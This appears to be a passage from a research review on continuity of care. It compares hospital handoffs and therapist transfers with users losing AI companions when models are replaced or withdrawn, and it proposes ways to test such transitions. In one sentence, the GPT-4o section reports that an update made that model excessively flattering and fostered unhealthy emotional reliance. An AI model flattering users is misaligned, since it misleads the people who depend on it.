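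Training also wears off or fails to change practice. Marquez, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, watched 38 handoffs at a children's hospital in California where every resident receives I-PASS training each year. Half had some failure. Twelve lacked adequate contingency plans, and ten included incorrect information.

Doctors reliably pass on more of the important information when they use a structured handoff format. The format probably also prevents some errors, but the size of that benefit is uncertain outside the hospitals where its developers measured it.

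### When residents change over

Residents also change wards every few weeks and permanently hand over their patients. Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, studied 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals. Patients were more likely to die in the hospital if their intern (a first-year resident) rotated off during their stay, whether or not a more senior resident did too. Deaths within 30 and 90 days were more common whenever either doctor rotated off, including when only the more senior resident did.

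However, patients who stay longer are more likely to be in the hospital on changeover day. If residents change every 30 days, a three-day stay has about a 1 in 10 chance of including a changeover, and a 15-day stay has a 1 in 2 chance. Patients with long stays are usually sicker, so they would die more often even if changeovers did no harm. Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay, but they also tried a comparison that avoids most of the problem. They compared patients admitted in the two days before a changeover with patients admitted on the same two days of the week two weeks later. The difference in deaths was no longer significant.

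Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, used a similar approach with 95,282 patients in Toronto, where residents normally change on the first Monday of the month. They compared patients whose first Monday after admission was a changeover day with patients whose first Monday was not. Those who had a changeover stayed in hospital 0.2 days longer, perhaps because new doctors hesitated to discharge people they did not know. They were no more likely to die or to need intensive care.

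The Toronto hospitals also tried a form of overlap. From July 2013, they moved the senior doctors' changeover to a Wednesday or Thursday, so that new residents would start under someone who already knew the patients. A changeover was linked to a 5 percent longer stay before this and 2 percent afterward. The difference was not statistically significant, so overlap might help a little or not at all.

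Handoffs may be riskier for people who are already very ill. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) studied older Medicare patients treated by hospitalists, fully trained doctors who work in the hospital for several days in a row. It compared patients admitted near the end of a doctor's run of shifts, who were more likely to have a handoff, with those admitted near the start. Among 597,288 admissions, 10.6 percent of patients in each group died within 30 days. In the sickest quarter, the rates were 27.8 percent for patients admitted near the end and 26.8 percent for those admitted near the start.

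This result was exploratory, and a French study of intensive care suggests the opposite. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* found no significant overall effect on deaths when residents rotated, but deaths rose among less severely ill patients. The evidence is too mixed to say which patients a handoff endangers most.

### A handoff between two models

Suppose a woman has talked to the same chatbot most evenings since March. That month she mentioned that she used to harm herself and had last done so in January. It is now September. Twice in the past two weeks she has described urges to hurt herself, both times after a phone call with her father, and both times calling her sister helped. She sees a counselor on Thursdays. On Tuesday she said she would tell him about the urges, and on Wednesday the company replaces the model.

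Her saved-memory list contains "has a history of self-harm", "has a sister named Dana" and "sees a counselor on Thursdays", along with her running schedule and favorite recipes. Her custom instructions are "be direct" and "don't lecture me". The table compares the list and instructions with a summary in the I-PASS format.

| Part | I-PASS-style summary | Transcript | Saved-memory list | Custom instructions |
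|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Watcher: no self-harm since January, but two recent urges | The evidence, but no overall judgment | A history of self-harm, with no dates | Nothing |
| Patient summary | Urges followed calls with her father; calling her sister helped | Every detail, scattered over six months | That she has a sister | Nothing |
| Action list | After Thursday, ask whether she told her counselor | Her plan, in one message from Tuesday | The day of her appointment | Nothing |
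| Contingency plan | If she mentions a call with her father, ask how she is coping. If she might hurt herself, ask about immediate danger, give her a crisis line and urge her to contact her sister or emergency services | The pattern, if the new model connects the two evenings | Nothing | "Don't lecture me", which the new model could take as a reason not to ask |
| Synthesis | The new model repeats the main points, and she corrects them | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

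The old model could draft this summary before it is retired, and the woman could decide whether to pass on all of it, part of it or none. She should also be able to correct it. The new model may rely more on a confidently worded summary than on an old conversation, so a mistake in the summary could do more damage.

Even a perfect summary would not transfer responsibility the way a hospital handoff does. The night doctor can go and check on a patient, but most chatbots respond only when the user opens the app. The counselor has clinical responsibility for her, so the most useful item on the list is probably the one that gets her to talk to him.

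### Why a complete record is not a handoff

By the Geneva study's measures, a full transcript of the woman's conversations is complete but has very low relevance. If ten of its 5,000 statements are essential, completeness is 100 percent and relevance is 0.2 percent. The transcript also omits conclusions that nobody wrote down, such as the judgment that she has been at higher risk for the past two weeks.

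Some doctors think the patient's record is enough for a handoff. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, 2025) interviewed 13 hospitalists and other clinicians after a trial of a written handoff tool. Staff had used the tool only 45 percent of the time, and they abandoned it when the trial ended. Most said that ordinary chart notes and the hospital's chat system were adequate and quicker, since a doctor who gets a call about a patient opens the chart anyway.

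That works when someone calls. But one participant pointed out that a clinician covering 100 patients at night needs to know which of them the day team was worried about. Another had written recommendations in the tool, but night staff did not carry them out because they had to look for them. A saved memory has the same weakness if the software doesn't supply it at the right moment, or if the new model receives it and doesn't act on it.

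### Where software has the advantage

Harvard Medical School notes that doctors at the end of a shift may be tired and rushed, which makes them more likely to leave out key information. A model doesn't get tired, and it can fill in a five-part template as carefully for its last user as for its first. Irrelevant material is also less of a problem for a model, which can read six months of conversations in moments. The software can link each line of a summary to the message it came from, so that the new model or the user can check it.

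A company can also test the handoff in advance by running the old and new models on the same conversation, with the same stored text. It can do this as long as it keeps both sets of weights. After a doctor leaves, by contrast, no one can find out what he would have told a patient that night.

None of the hospital studies tested a handoff between AI models. Companies' export and migration tools only move text to a new model, and don't measure how well the model uses it. Crisis-detection scores don't measure this either if the tests cover only whether a model recognizes danger in the current conversation.

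The Geneva method would adapt well to this question. Researchers could invent several hundred users, have clinicians list the essential facts about each, and give a new model either the transcripts, the saved memories or an I-PASS-style summary. They would then score how the model uses the facts. In the example above, the model would pass if it asked on Friday how the session with the counselor had gone. Giving the old model the same material would show how much of any failure came from the replacement, since the old model might also have failed to ask.

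Persona would need a separate test, because a model could remember every fact about the woman and still sound unfamiliar to her. Researchers could give both models the same memories and style instructions, show regular users unlabeled replies from each, and ask which came from the model they knew. If users did no better than chance, the instructions would have preserved the old model's manner, at least in short exchanges.

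## What happens to the therapeutic relationship when a therapist leaves

A psychotherapy patient may have spent a year telling her therapist things she has told no one else, whereas a hospital doctor handing over at the end of a shift may have known the patient for only a few hours. When a therapist finishes training or goes on parental leave, the clinic can pass on the notes, but the patient still has to get used to someone new. Researchers have asked patients in this position to rate the relationship after every session, and these studies are the closest clinical evidence on the trust reset that follows a model replacement.

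### How researchers measure the alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and therapist, and their agreement on the treatment's goals and methods. *An understudied species* (Zimmermann, 2019) describes how a university clinic in Trier, Germany, measures it. After each session, patients use a touchscreen to rate four statements, such as "Today I felt comfortable with the therapist", from −3 (not at all) to +3 (exactly). Therapists rate three statements of their own. Before each session, patients also answer 11 questions about their distress over the past week.

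Patients who rate the alliance highly tend to do better. Zimmermann cites two meta-analyses that found average correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 between alliance and outcome. Squared, these correlations mean that the alliance accounts for about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. This link is modest, but it is much stronger than the link between outcomes and how faithfully a therapist follows the treatment manual.

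The correlation could mean that people like their therapist more once they feel better. Ratings from every session let researchers check which change comes first. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis of the first seven sessions in which the alliance and patients' improvement influenced each other. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 client-therapist pairs in the Philippines over eight to ten sessions and found that a person's alliance rating mainly predicted how good they would find the next session. A fall in the alliance is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a patient is getting worse.

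### Patients who agreed to a new therapist

*What happens when the therapist leaves?* (Zimmermann, Reiser and colleagues, 2019) used the Trier ratings to study 124 patients who changed therapists during cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that targets unhelpful thoughts and habits. Nearly half had depression as their main diagnosis. The therapists were trainees with at least 1,000 hours of clinical experience, and a senior clinician supervised every fourth session.

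The researchers compared ratings from the last session with the old therapist to ratings from the first session with the new one. They then tracked the ratings over the first five sessions with the new therapist.

| | Patients' ratings | Therapists' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Drop at the transfer | 0.42 points | 0.55 points |
| Estimated rating at the first session with the new therapist | 2.07 | 1.51 |
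| Gain per session after that | 0.11 points | 0.09 points |
| Sessions needed to regain the average level before the transfer | 2.93 | 5.05 |
| 95 percent range for that number | 1.28 to 4.61 | 2.97 to 7.14 |

The drop was statistically significant for both patients and therapists, but patients still rated the new therapist about 2 out of 3 at the first session. Their symptoms did not change significantly. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that transfers do no lasting harm to the alliance or to symptoms, although five sessions is a short time to judge lasting effects.

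The recovery time estimated from therapists' ratings is less reliable than the one estimated from patients' ratings. The ratings before and after the transfer came from different therapists, who may have had different standards. The estimate of 5.05 sessions also lies just beyond the five sessions in the analysis, so it depends on the trend continuing.

Patients seem to have built a new relationship almost from scratch. Their ratings with the first therapist began at 1.95 and rose by 0.10 per session, and their ratings with the second followed a very similar pattern. The number of sessions with the first therapist made no difference. Patients who had rated the first therapist highly also tended to rate the second highly. Zimmermann suggests that some people form relationships more easily or just give higher marks on questionnaires.

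Recovery varied a lot between patients, and some rated the new alliance far below the average. Over the five sessions, symptoms trended downward for 72 patients and upward for 52. Some of those 52 would probably have got worse with their old therapist too, but the study had no comparison group at the same stage of treatment, so it can't show how many.

### Patients missing from the study

All 124 patients had agreed to continue with a new therapist and had attended at least one session with them. The clinic collected no data on patients who refused. Patients who left after one or two sessions contributed fewer ratings, so the later averages overrepresent those who were willing to stay.

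Leaving out patients who drop out after a transfer could make a large difference to a study's results. *Working with Transfer Clients* (Thompson and Marmarosh, 2016) reports that dropout after a transfer was as high as 69 percent in research from 1979 and 1986. Suppose 69 of 100 patients leave and the other 31 recover within three sessions. A study of those 31 would report a quick recovery, even though most of the patients had lost their treatment. There is no sign that Trier lost anywhere near that many, but nobody counted how many patients left after a transfer there.

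Studies comparing patients who changed therapists with patients who kept theirs have had mixed results. Zimmermann describes a 1995 study by Flowers and Booraem in which patients who changed therapists were less satisfied for a while but ended treatment about as well as the others. In *Examining Differences in Treatment Duration, Outcomes, and Therapeutic Alliance* (2023), Shaw, Ko and colleagues found that adults who changed therapists at a training clinic improved less than those who did not, but children did equally well either way.

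A Dutch trial avoided the selection problem by assigning patients at random. According to HCPLive's *Switching Therapists for Psychotherapy Offers No Advantage in MDD* (2026), the trial included 163 people with depression who had not responded to a first course of therapy. They received up to 16 more sessions with the same therapist, with a new therapist, or with a new therapist who used a different method. Symptoms fell modestly overall, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

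This is good evidence that changing therapists doesn't have to set people back. It also gives little support to the idea that patients benefit because a new clinician notices things the previous one missed, as seems to have happened with some Danish patients who changed doctors. But the therapy patients probably had less to lose than most, because therapy with their first therapist had not worked.

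### When a change of therapist goes badly

The most worrying result comes from a German hospital that treats people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships and an intense fear of abandonment. *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout* (Steuwe, Berg and colleagues, 2017) studied 89 inpatients with the disorder or some of its features. Each had a one-hour briefing with a therapist and began treatment two or three months later. The hospital tried to assign patients to the therapist who had briefed them, but often couldn't because of scheduling.

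Of the 47 patients who got a different therapist, 19 (40.4 percent) left treatment early, compared with 3 of the 42 who kept the same therapist (7.1 percent). The hospital never changed a therapist for clinical reasons, so it is less likely that the patients who got a new one were harder to treat from the start.

The effect is surprising because patients had known the first therapist only briefly and had heard at the briefing that their therapist would probably change. None of those who dropped out gave the change as a reason, and in half of these cases the ward itself ended the treatment, for example after repeated drinking or an attack on another patient. Steuwe and colleagues suggest that patients may have idealized the first therapist, or feared that the agreements they had made at the briefing no longer counted.

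The same team then repeated the study with 44 patients and measured the alliance directly. *Therapeutic alliance and dropout in patients with borderline pathology* (Steuwe, Berg and colleagues, 2023) found that a weak alliance in the first week predicted dropout, but a change of therapist did not significantly predict either a weak alliance or dropout. Of the patients who had a new therapist, 39 percent dropped out (13 of 33), almost exactly the rate in the earlier study, compared with 18 percent (2 of 11) of those who kept the same therapist. With only 11 people in the latter group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

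Steuwe and colleagues offer another explanation. Three-quarters of the patients in the second study changed therapists, compared with about half in the first, so a change may have felt more normal and less like a personal rejection. If so, a company that moves all its users to a new model on the same day might cause less hurt than one that seems to single some out.

It is hard to tell in advance who will struggle. In the 2017 study, overall symptom severity did not predict dropout, and patients who also had post-traumatic stress disorder were less likely to drop out. Zimmermann cites a study of 35 adults in which distress tended to rise after a transfer among men and among people who avoid closeness. According to Thompson and Marmarosh, clients are less likely to drop out if they had a long relationship with the previous therapist or have been through a transfer before.

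Repeated changes may be harder to bear. In *Experiences of service transitions in Australian early intervention psychosis services*, almost half the participants talked about staff turnover, and they mostly described feeling angry, sad or "passed around". One supporter counted more than ten care coordinators in three years. *The association between continuity of care and readmission to hospital* links more frequent changes of coordinator to longer hospital stays for people with severe psychosis, though three earlier studies found no such link.

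On the other hand, some treatment programs change therapists deliberately. *Confronting trauma as a team* describes intensive PTSD treatment in which several therapists take turns with each patient, and cites evidence that patients can form an alliance with the whole team. Patients interviewed for *Exhausting, but necessary* said that accessible ward staff and a supportive team made them feel safe. Patients at the Swedish primary care centers could similarly rely on the center when a doctor left. For AI users, the product or its persona would have to provide that continuity.

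### What seems to make a transfer easier

Therapists have professional duties when they end treatment, but research offers them little guidance on how to do it well. Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025), in *Termination of psychotherapy*, reviewed 67 studies and identified several things that seem to help:

- Therapists should raise the ending early and leave time to talk about it. Trainee psychiatrists often put off telling patients that they are leaving, because they feel guilty or anxious.
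- Patients need room to be sad or angry about the loss. The new therapist has to accept those feelings, and the comparisons with the old therapist, without becoming defensive.
- The clinic can arrange a meeting between the old and new therapists. Patients may be more anxious when this doesn't happen.

Zimmermann describes a 2011 study by Clark and colleagues in which transfers were more likely to succeed when the patient had more joint sessions with both therapists. Clark's team recommended at least four joint sessions. But a patient who is already coping well may be more willing to attend them, so the correlation doesn't show that the sessions caused the success.

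The evidence for all this advice is weak. The review's discussion of transfers relies on three studies, and its main findings about what helps come from accounts by trainee therapists. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' quality. They also left out research on patients with borderline personality disorder and patients who quit early, the two groups for whom a good ending might matter most. Much of the research is more than a decade old.

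Nobody knows how much notice is best, either. One study in the review found that therapists spent about 8 percent of a planned treatment on its ending, and another put the figure at 17 percent. For the average Trier patient, who had 54 sessions, that would be about four to nine sessions. Neither study tested whether more time helped. A third study found that patients thought no better of a counselor who brought up the ending in the first session.

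Another reason to avoid an abrupt ending is that patients report more regret and other negative feelings after endings they did not choose. Those whose therapist stops replying describe frustration, anxiety and resentment.

### A quick-recovery hypothesis for AI

These studies suggest the hypothesis that most AI users will feel comfortable with a new model within a few conversations, provided it is competent and the company has prepared them for the change. A vulnerable minority would take much longer or give up.

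The first part has the best support, from the Trier study and the Dutch trial. The two conditions are less certain. The new therapists in Trier worked under supervision and used the same type of therapy as the old ones, so the study can't show what happens when the successor is worse. Supervisors there also discussed upcoming transfers with the therapists, but the clinic did not record how much notice patients received. The evidence for a vulnerable minority is mainly one striking result that a smaller study failed to confirm.

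AI users might recover faster than therapy patients. A new model can have the user's stored history from the first message, and someone who chats for hours could fit the equivalent of three sessions into one evening. But AI users might also recover more slowly. Trier's patients agreed to the transfer, and most people can understand a therapist leaving to have a baby. By contrast, a company chooses to retire a model, and the user may see no good reason why.

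In therapy, the alliance matters partly because it helps the treatment work, so a weaker bond with a new chatbot is not always a loss. Someone who had come to depend on the old model and neglect friends could feel less attached to its replacement and be better off.

### How to test it

A company or an independent team with access to its users could test the hypothesis during a planned replacement. It would need to measure several things:

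- Who was using the old model before the announcement, so that people who leave still count. Researchers would need permission to contact them outside the app. Public posts by grieving users are no substitute, because people who adjusted easily have little reason to write.
- The alliance, with the same few questions after conversations for several weeks before the announcement and at least two months after the change. Ratings taken only after the announcement might already be lower.
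- Distress, loneliness and contact with other people, separately from feelings about the model.
- Possible signs of vulnerability, such as fear of abandonment, past losses and how much other support the person has. Researchers would have to record these before the change, or they could end up calling people vulnerable simply because they did badly.
- The competence of the new model, which independent raters could judge from its replies to the same messages.

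Researchers could stagger the rollout to create a comparison group. They could also randomly vary how users are prepared, giving some two weeks' notice and others two months, or letting some use both models for a while.

The sample would have to be large, because an average can hide a badly affected minority. Suppose 95 percent of users recover completely and 5 percent end up 2 points lower on the Trier scale. The average loss is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 points, about what Trier's patients gained in a single session. Researchers should therefore report how many people remain well below their old rating and how many have left.

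The hypothesis would be wrong about quick recovery if most users were still well below their old ratings after two months with a competent model, and wrong about preparation if people given no notice recovered as well as those given two months' notice.

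## Case reports and interviews: Replika, Soulmate, GPT-4o, China's companion apps and Character.AI

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when companies altered or withdrew AI companions. These involved 19 services, and most occurred at apps built for companionship. Researchers and journalists have interviewed some of the people who lost a companion this way. These interviews are the closest equivalent to the Trier patients' reports about changing therapists, though nobody measured how the interviewees were doing before the change.

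Interviews can show how a replacement hurts someone and how severe the harm can be, but not how often it happens. Thousands of people used the companion app Soulmate, according to Syracuse University, and 58 of them answered a researcher's questions when it closed. If the app had 5,000 users, that would be about 1 percent, and the answers could look the same whether 50 people were grieving or 4,000. Do and colleagues' list of events is also selective. Unless a change cut users off completely, they counted it only if they found evidence that users had reacted badly, so the list leaves out replacements that nobody minded.

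| Event | What changed | Notice | What users could do | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | The app stopped erotic roleplay | None | Keep using the altered companion | Yes, in March, for existing users |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | The whole service closed | About a week | Say goodbye and copy what they could | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT | Very little | Use GPT-5 | Yes, within days, for paying users |
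| Character.AI, November 2025 | Under-18s lost open-ended chat | About a month | Use the app's other features | No |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT | 15 days | Use newer models with adjustable warmth | No |
| Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | Both withdrew their companion characters | About 12 days at Doubao | Doubao: move characters to another app by 15 October. Qwen: no grace period | No |

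### Replika: a companion that was still there but different

Replika lets users design a companion and pay for extra options, such as making it a partner or spouse. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* recounts that Italy's data-protection regulator barred the app in early 2023 because it didn't check users' ages and might be showing sexual comments to children. Soon afterward, in February, Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning. In March it let users go back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February.

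In between, users could still open the app and find a companion with the same name. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some described it as "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized". Psychologists call a loss ambiguous when it remains unverified or unresolved, as when a relative goes missing and the family doesn't know whether to grieve or keep hoping. An altered companion can put its user in a similar position because it is neither fully present nor fully gone.

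*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes one such loss in detail. Hollis, a doctoral researcher in psychology, used a Replika forum to find an autistic businesswoman, whom she calls Andrea, and corresponded with her from May to October 2025. Andrea said her companion, Xander, was her first real friend in decades. She could write instead of speaking, didn't have to hide her autistic traits, and could turn to the app during burnout or when sounds and lights overwhelmed her.

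Then, by her account, an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status. A later reset kept only the name. Andrea tried prompts that other users had shared, used logs of old conversations, and turned to ChatGPT, Gemini and Nomi, another companion app. None of this restored the bond. She wouldn't delete Xander and kept paying for two subscriptions while trying to get her money back.

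She also grieved mostly in private. She told Hollis that she tried not to cry in front of her husband, and even her therapist, a grief specialist, recognized the loss only occasionally. The grief researcher Kenneth Doka coined the term disenfranchised grief for mourning a loss that people can't openly acknowledge or get support for. A11y Paradise's *Disenfranchised Grief* gives the death of an ex-partner or a pet as examples. Andrea's grief was disenfranchised because few people around her thought there was anything to mourn. Her loss was also ambiguous, since she couldn't tell whether Xander was gone for good.

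Hollis had little means of checking Andrea's story, presumably including whether an update caused the changes. Hollis proposes 30 days' notice before a major personality change, the option to keep an older version, a way to export the relationship's history, a formal process for ending the relationship, and pointers to grief support. A single case can't show whether any of these would work. Keeping the older version would have addressed Andrea's problem most directly, and Replika had offered existing users something similar in 2023.

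The harm is also harder to count when people grieve privately. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that people who expect to be judged may play down their distress. A company looking for problems after a change could therefore miss that distress, so seeing few complaints on a forum doesn't prove that nobody was hurt.

### Soulmate: a final ending

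Soulmate's users learned in September 2023 that the app would close for good in about a week, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. In the days before and after the shutdown, Banks asked 58 users how they understood the loss and how they were coping.

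Most described it as a death, literal or metaphorical, while some described it as the end of a relationship or the deletion of a piece of software. Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship* quotes a user who had lost an imagined household that included a dog: "She is dead along with the family we created". A man whom Scientific American calls Mike said he felt he was losing the love of his life.

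Banks told Scientific American that these users understood the chatbot wasn't a person but considered their feelings about the connection real. Many said they had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic. That may mean such people are hurt more often, or only that more of them used the app or answered the questions.

Users often planned the ending together with the companion, and some held digital funerals. This resembles the advice that therapists raise an ending early and leave time to talk about it. Most users also saved a description of the companion's persona so they could recreate the companion on another service. Banks collected the answers too soon to find out whether the copies satisfied users or how long the grief lasted.

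A clear ending may be easier to accept than an ambiguous one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 forum posts by people who had lost or left a companion. Those who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chat, watched the companion break down again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Those who thought the loss was final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

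The evidence for this difference is shaky, though. The same paper's summary of common patterns lists repeated attempts to fix the companion as the usual response, even among people who believed it had died permanently. Attachment could also influence beliefs about finality, since someone who badly wants a companion back has a reason to think it's possible. A company shouldn't conclude from this difference that a sudden, irreversible shutdown is kinder.

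### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

OpenAI did not market GPT-4o as a companion. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT, by Wu's calculation. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could have the model back. He also said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The restoration was partial, because from September ChatGPT's router could switch these users to another model when a conversation turned emotional.

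On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming, and because they liked its warmth. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now met those needs. For example, users could pick a "Friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the newer models sounded.

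OpenAI also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who had a choice, because free users couldn't select it. It also doesn't measure how much those 100,000 people relied on the model. Some of them thought a newer model set to sound warm was a poor substitute, and tried to build their own copies using the version of GPT-4o still available to developers.

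OpenAI saw part of what these users missed as a fault. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. A successor that felt exactly like GPT-4o might have had the same problems.

The best interviews about the first removal are in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). Between October and December 2025, the University of Toronto team interviewed 13 people with AI companions and analyzed 43 survey responses. None of the interviewees had set out to start a romance with a chatbot. The relationships grew out of job applications, work advice or creative writing, and had lasted about ten months on average. Six interviewees described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD.

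Many of them felt that OpenAI had silenced their companion, not that the companion had changed its mind about them. The new safety responses could also be hurtful. One person felt mocked for "oversharing", and another said the changes had taken away their ability to manage their own emotions and disrupted a routine they had built. The second complaint resembles a loss of management continuity more than a bereavement, because this person had a method for getting through the day and it stopped working.

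The changes rarely ended these relationships. People kept long documents about their companion and their shared history, and used "anchor words" to bring back its old manner. Others moved the companion to another company's model, where it often lost that manner even though they had kept its written description. For instance, they found Claude "nice" but less spontaneous than the companion had been on GPT-4o.

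Lee and colleagues recruited mostly through online communities for people with AI companions. Someone who gave up on AI in August was less likely to still be in those communities in October. The finding that relationships survived is therefore subject to the same selection bias as the Trier study, which included only patients who had agreed to a new therapist.

OpenAI's later withdrawals affect smaller groups. In 2026 it also retired GPT-4.5. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* reports that OpenAI plans to remove ChatGPT's two older voice modes on 11 December 2026, leaving only the newer Live mode. OpenAI says nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses Live. The article, published a month before the deadline, describes a small but very unhappy group of users who don't.

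### Doubao and Qwen: exports that many people could not use

In China, users lost AI companions because of new rules on humanlike AI services, which restrict products that encourage emotional dependence. On 15 July 2026, when the rules took effect, two general chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew the custom characters that people used as friends and partners. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Qwen's characters disappeared immediately. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them permanently.

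It's unclear how many people lost a character. Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million characters in May 2024. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but no newer count of characters is public.

凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") draws on a Chinese journalist's interviews with more than ten users to explain why so many rejected the official options. One graduate student, Xiaojing, saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before the shutdown. She could take screenshots of her conversations, or select messages by hand and import them into a separate app, but she could not export everything at once. At three seconds per message, a user with 35,000 messages would need about 29 hours to save them all.

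Xiaojing couldn't import any messages because another user had created the character she'd been talking to for 673 days. She wrote out its personality from memory and tried it in a different app, but the replies were incoherent. An export button alone wouldn't solve this problem for shared characters, because the creator and the user may both have a claim to them.

Another woman, Yezi, had modeled her character on an ex-boyfriend. The day after she saw the notice, she paid to have 35,000 messages exported. She summarized them in a few thousand Chinese characters and had a new version running within days. It had no sense of time, so it couldn't remind her to go to bed, and it no longer seemed to have a life of its own. Yezi was happy to have it anyway. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman with a nearly identical history, possibly the same person, who said no replacement had ever felt the same.

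Some people chose to say goodbye. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, thought a transferred character would no longer be the one she knew. On the last evening, she and the character were discussing dinner when she wrote that she was on her way home. The app replied that the character had been deleted. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice.

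Zhan Wei learned of the shutdown three days after it happened. She had been dealing with a death in her family and opened the app to talk about it. A notice inside an app can't reach someone who isn't opening it, and a crisis is a likely reason for someone to stay away and later return. An email or text message might have reached her in time.

Shame also affected what people said in public. Several users told 凤凰网 that friends or relatives had reacted with confusion or contempt, and one woman's mother thought she was delusional. When users organized to protest, many insisted that they had no emotional attachment and were defending their digital property. Someone who read only the protest posts could mistake disenfranchised grief for a dispute about ownership. Rumors spread that the shutdown was temporary, and some people refused to move their data. If they still hadn't moved it by Doubao's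 October deadline, they lost their characters for good.

Grief shows that these attachments were strong, but not that ending them left people worse off. The woman in Sixth Tone's report said that talking to a copy of her ex had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. Another user, Li, talked to her character for more than five hours a day, yet credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Researchers would need to follow both women for much longer than a few weeks to find out whether either is better off now.

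### Character.AI: keeping the chats means giving them to a new owner

Character.AI's first major withdrawal was a safety measure. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who think the ban was necessary, report that some users called it "absolute hell".

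A year later, on 12 October 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to sell itself. The app stayed open, but the company said it would wind the platform down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. On 5 November it posted the court's formal notice of the proposed sale as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), much of it in the language of bankruptcy law. Users waited about seven weeks to learn whether their characters were likely to survive.

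Character.AI named a winning bidder on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models, and said it would keep the service running. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories would move with the platform. A court still has to approve the sale. A hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

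For adult users, this would preserve far more than Soulmate's closure did, but only by giving their most private conversations to a company they didn't choose. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, arguing that Character.AI had promised never to sell such data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI initially tried to keep the bidder's backers secret and identified them as the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made disclosure a condition (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

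The company responded that the buyer would run a platform, not trade in data, and that the sale would exclude under-18 accounts. This protects minors' privacy, but whatever they still had on the service won't move to the new owner. Among adults, a default transfer suits those who care most about keeping a companion better than those who care most about keeping strangers from reading what they told it.

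### People who moved on

A few of the people Banks surveyed were merely disappointed that Soulmate had closed, according to Syracuse University. In the forum posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, some users treated a change as an annoying technical fault and asked whether anyone else had the same problem. These users rarely named the chatbot or called it "he" or "she", whereas people who wrote about a partner or a soulmate tended to describe heartbreak. However, the researchers judged attachment and distress from the same posts, so an expressive writer could seem both very attached and very distressed.

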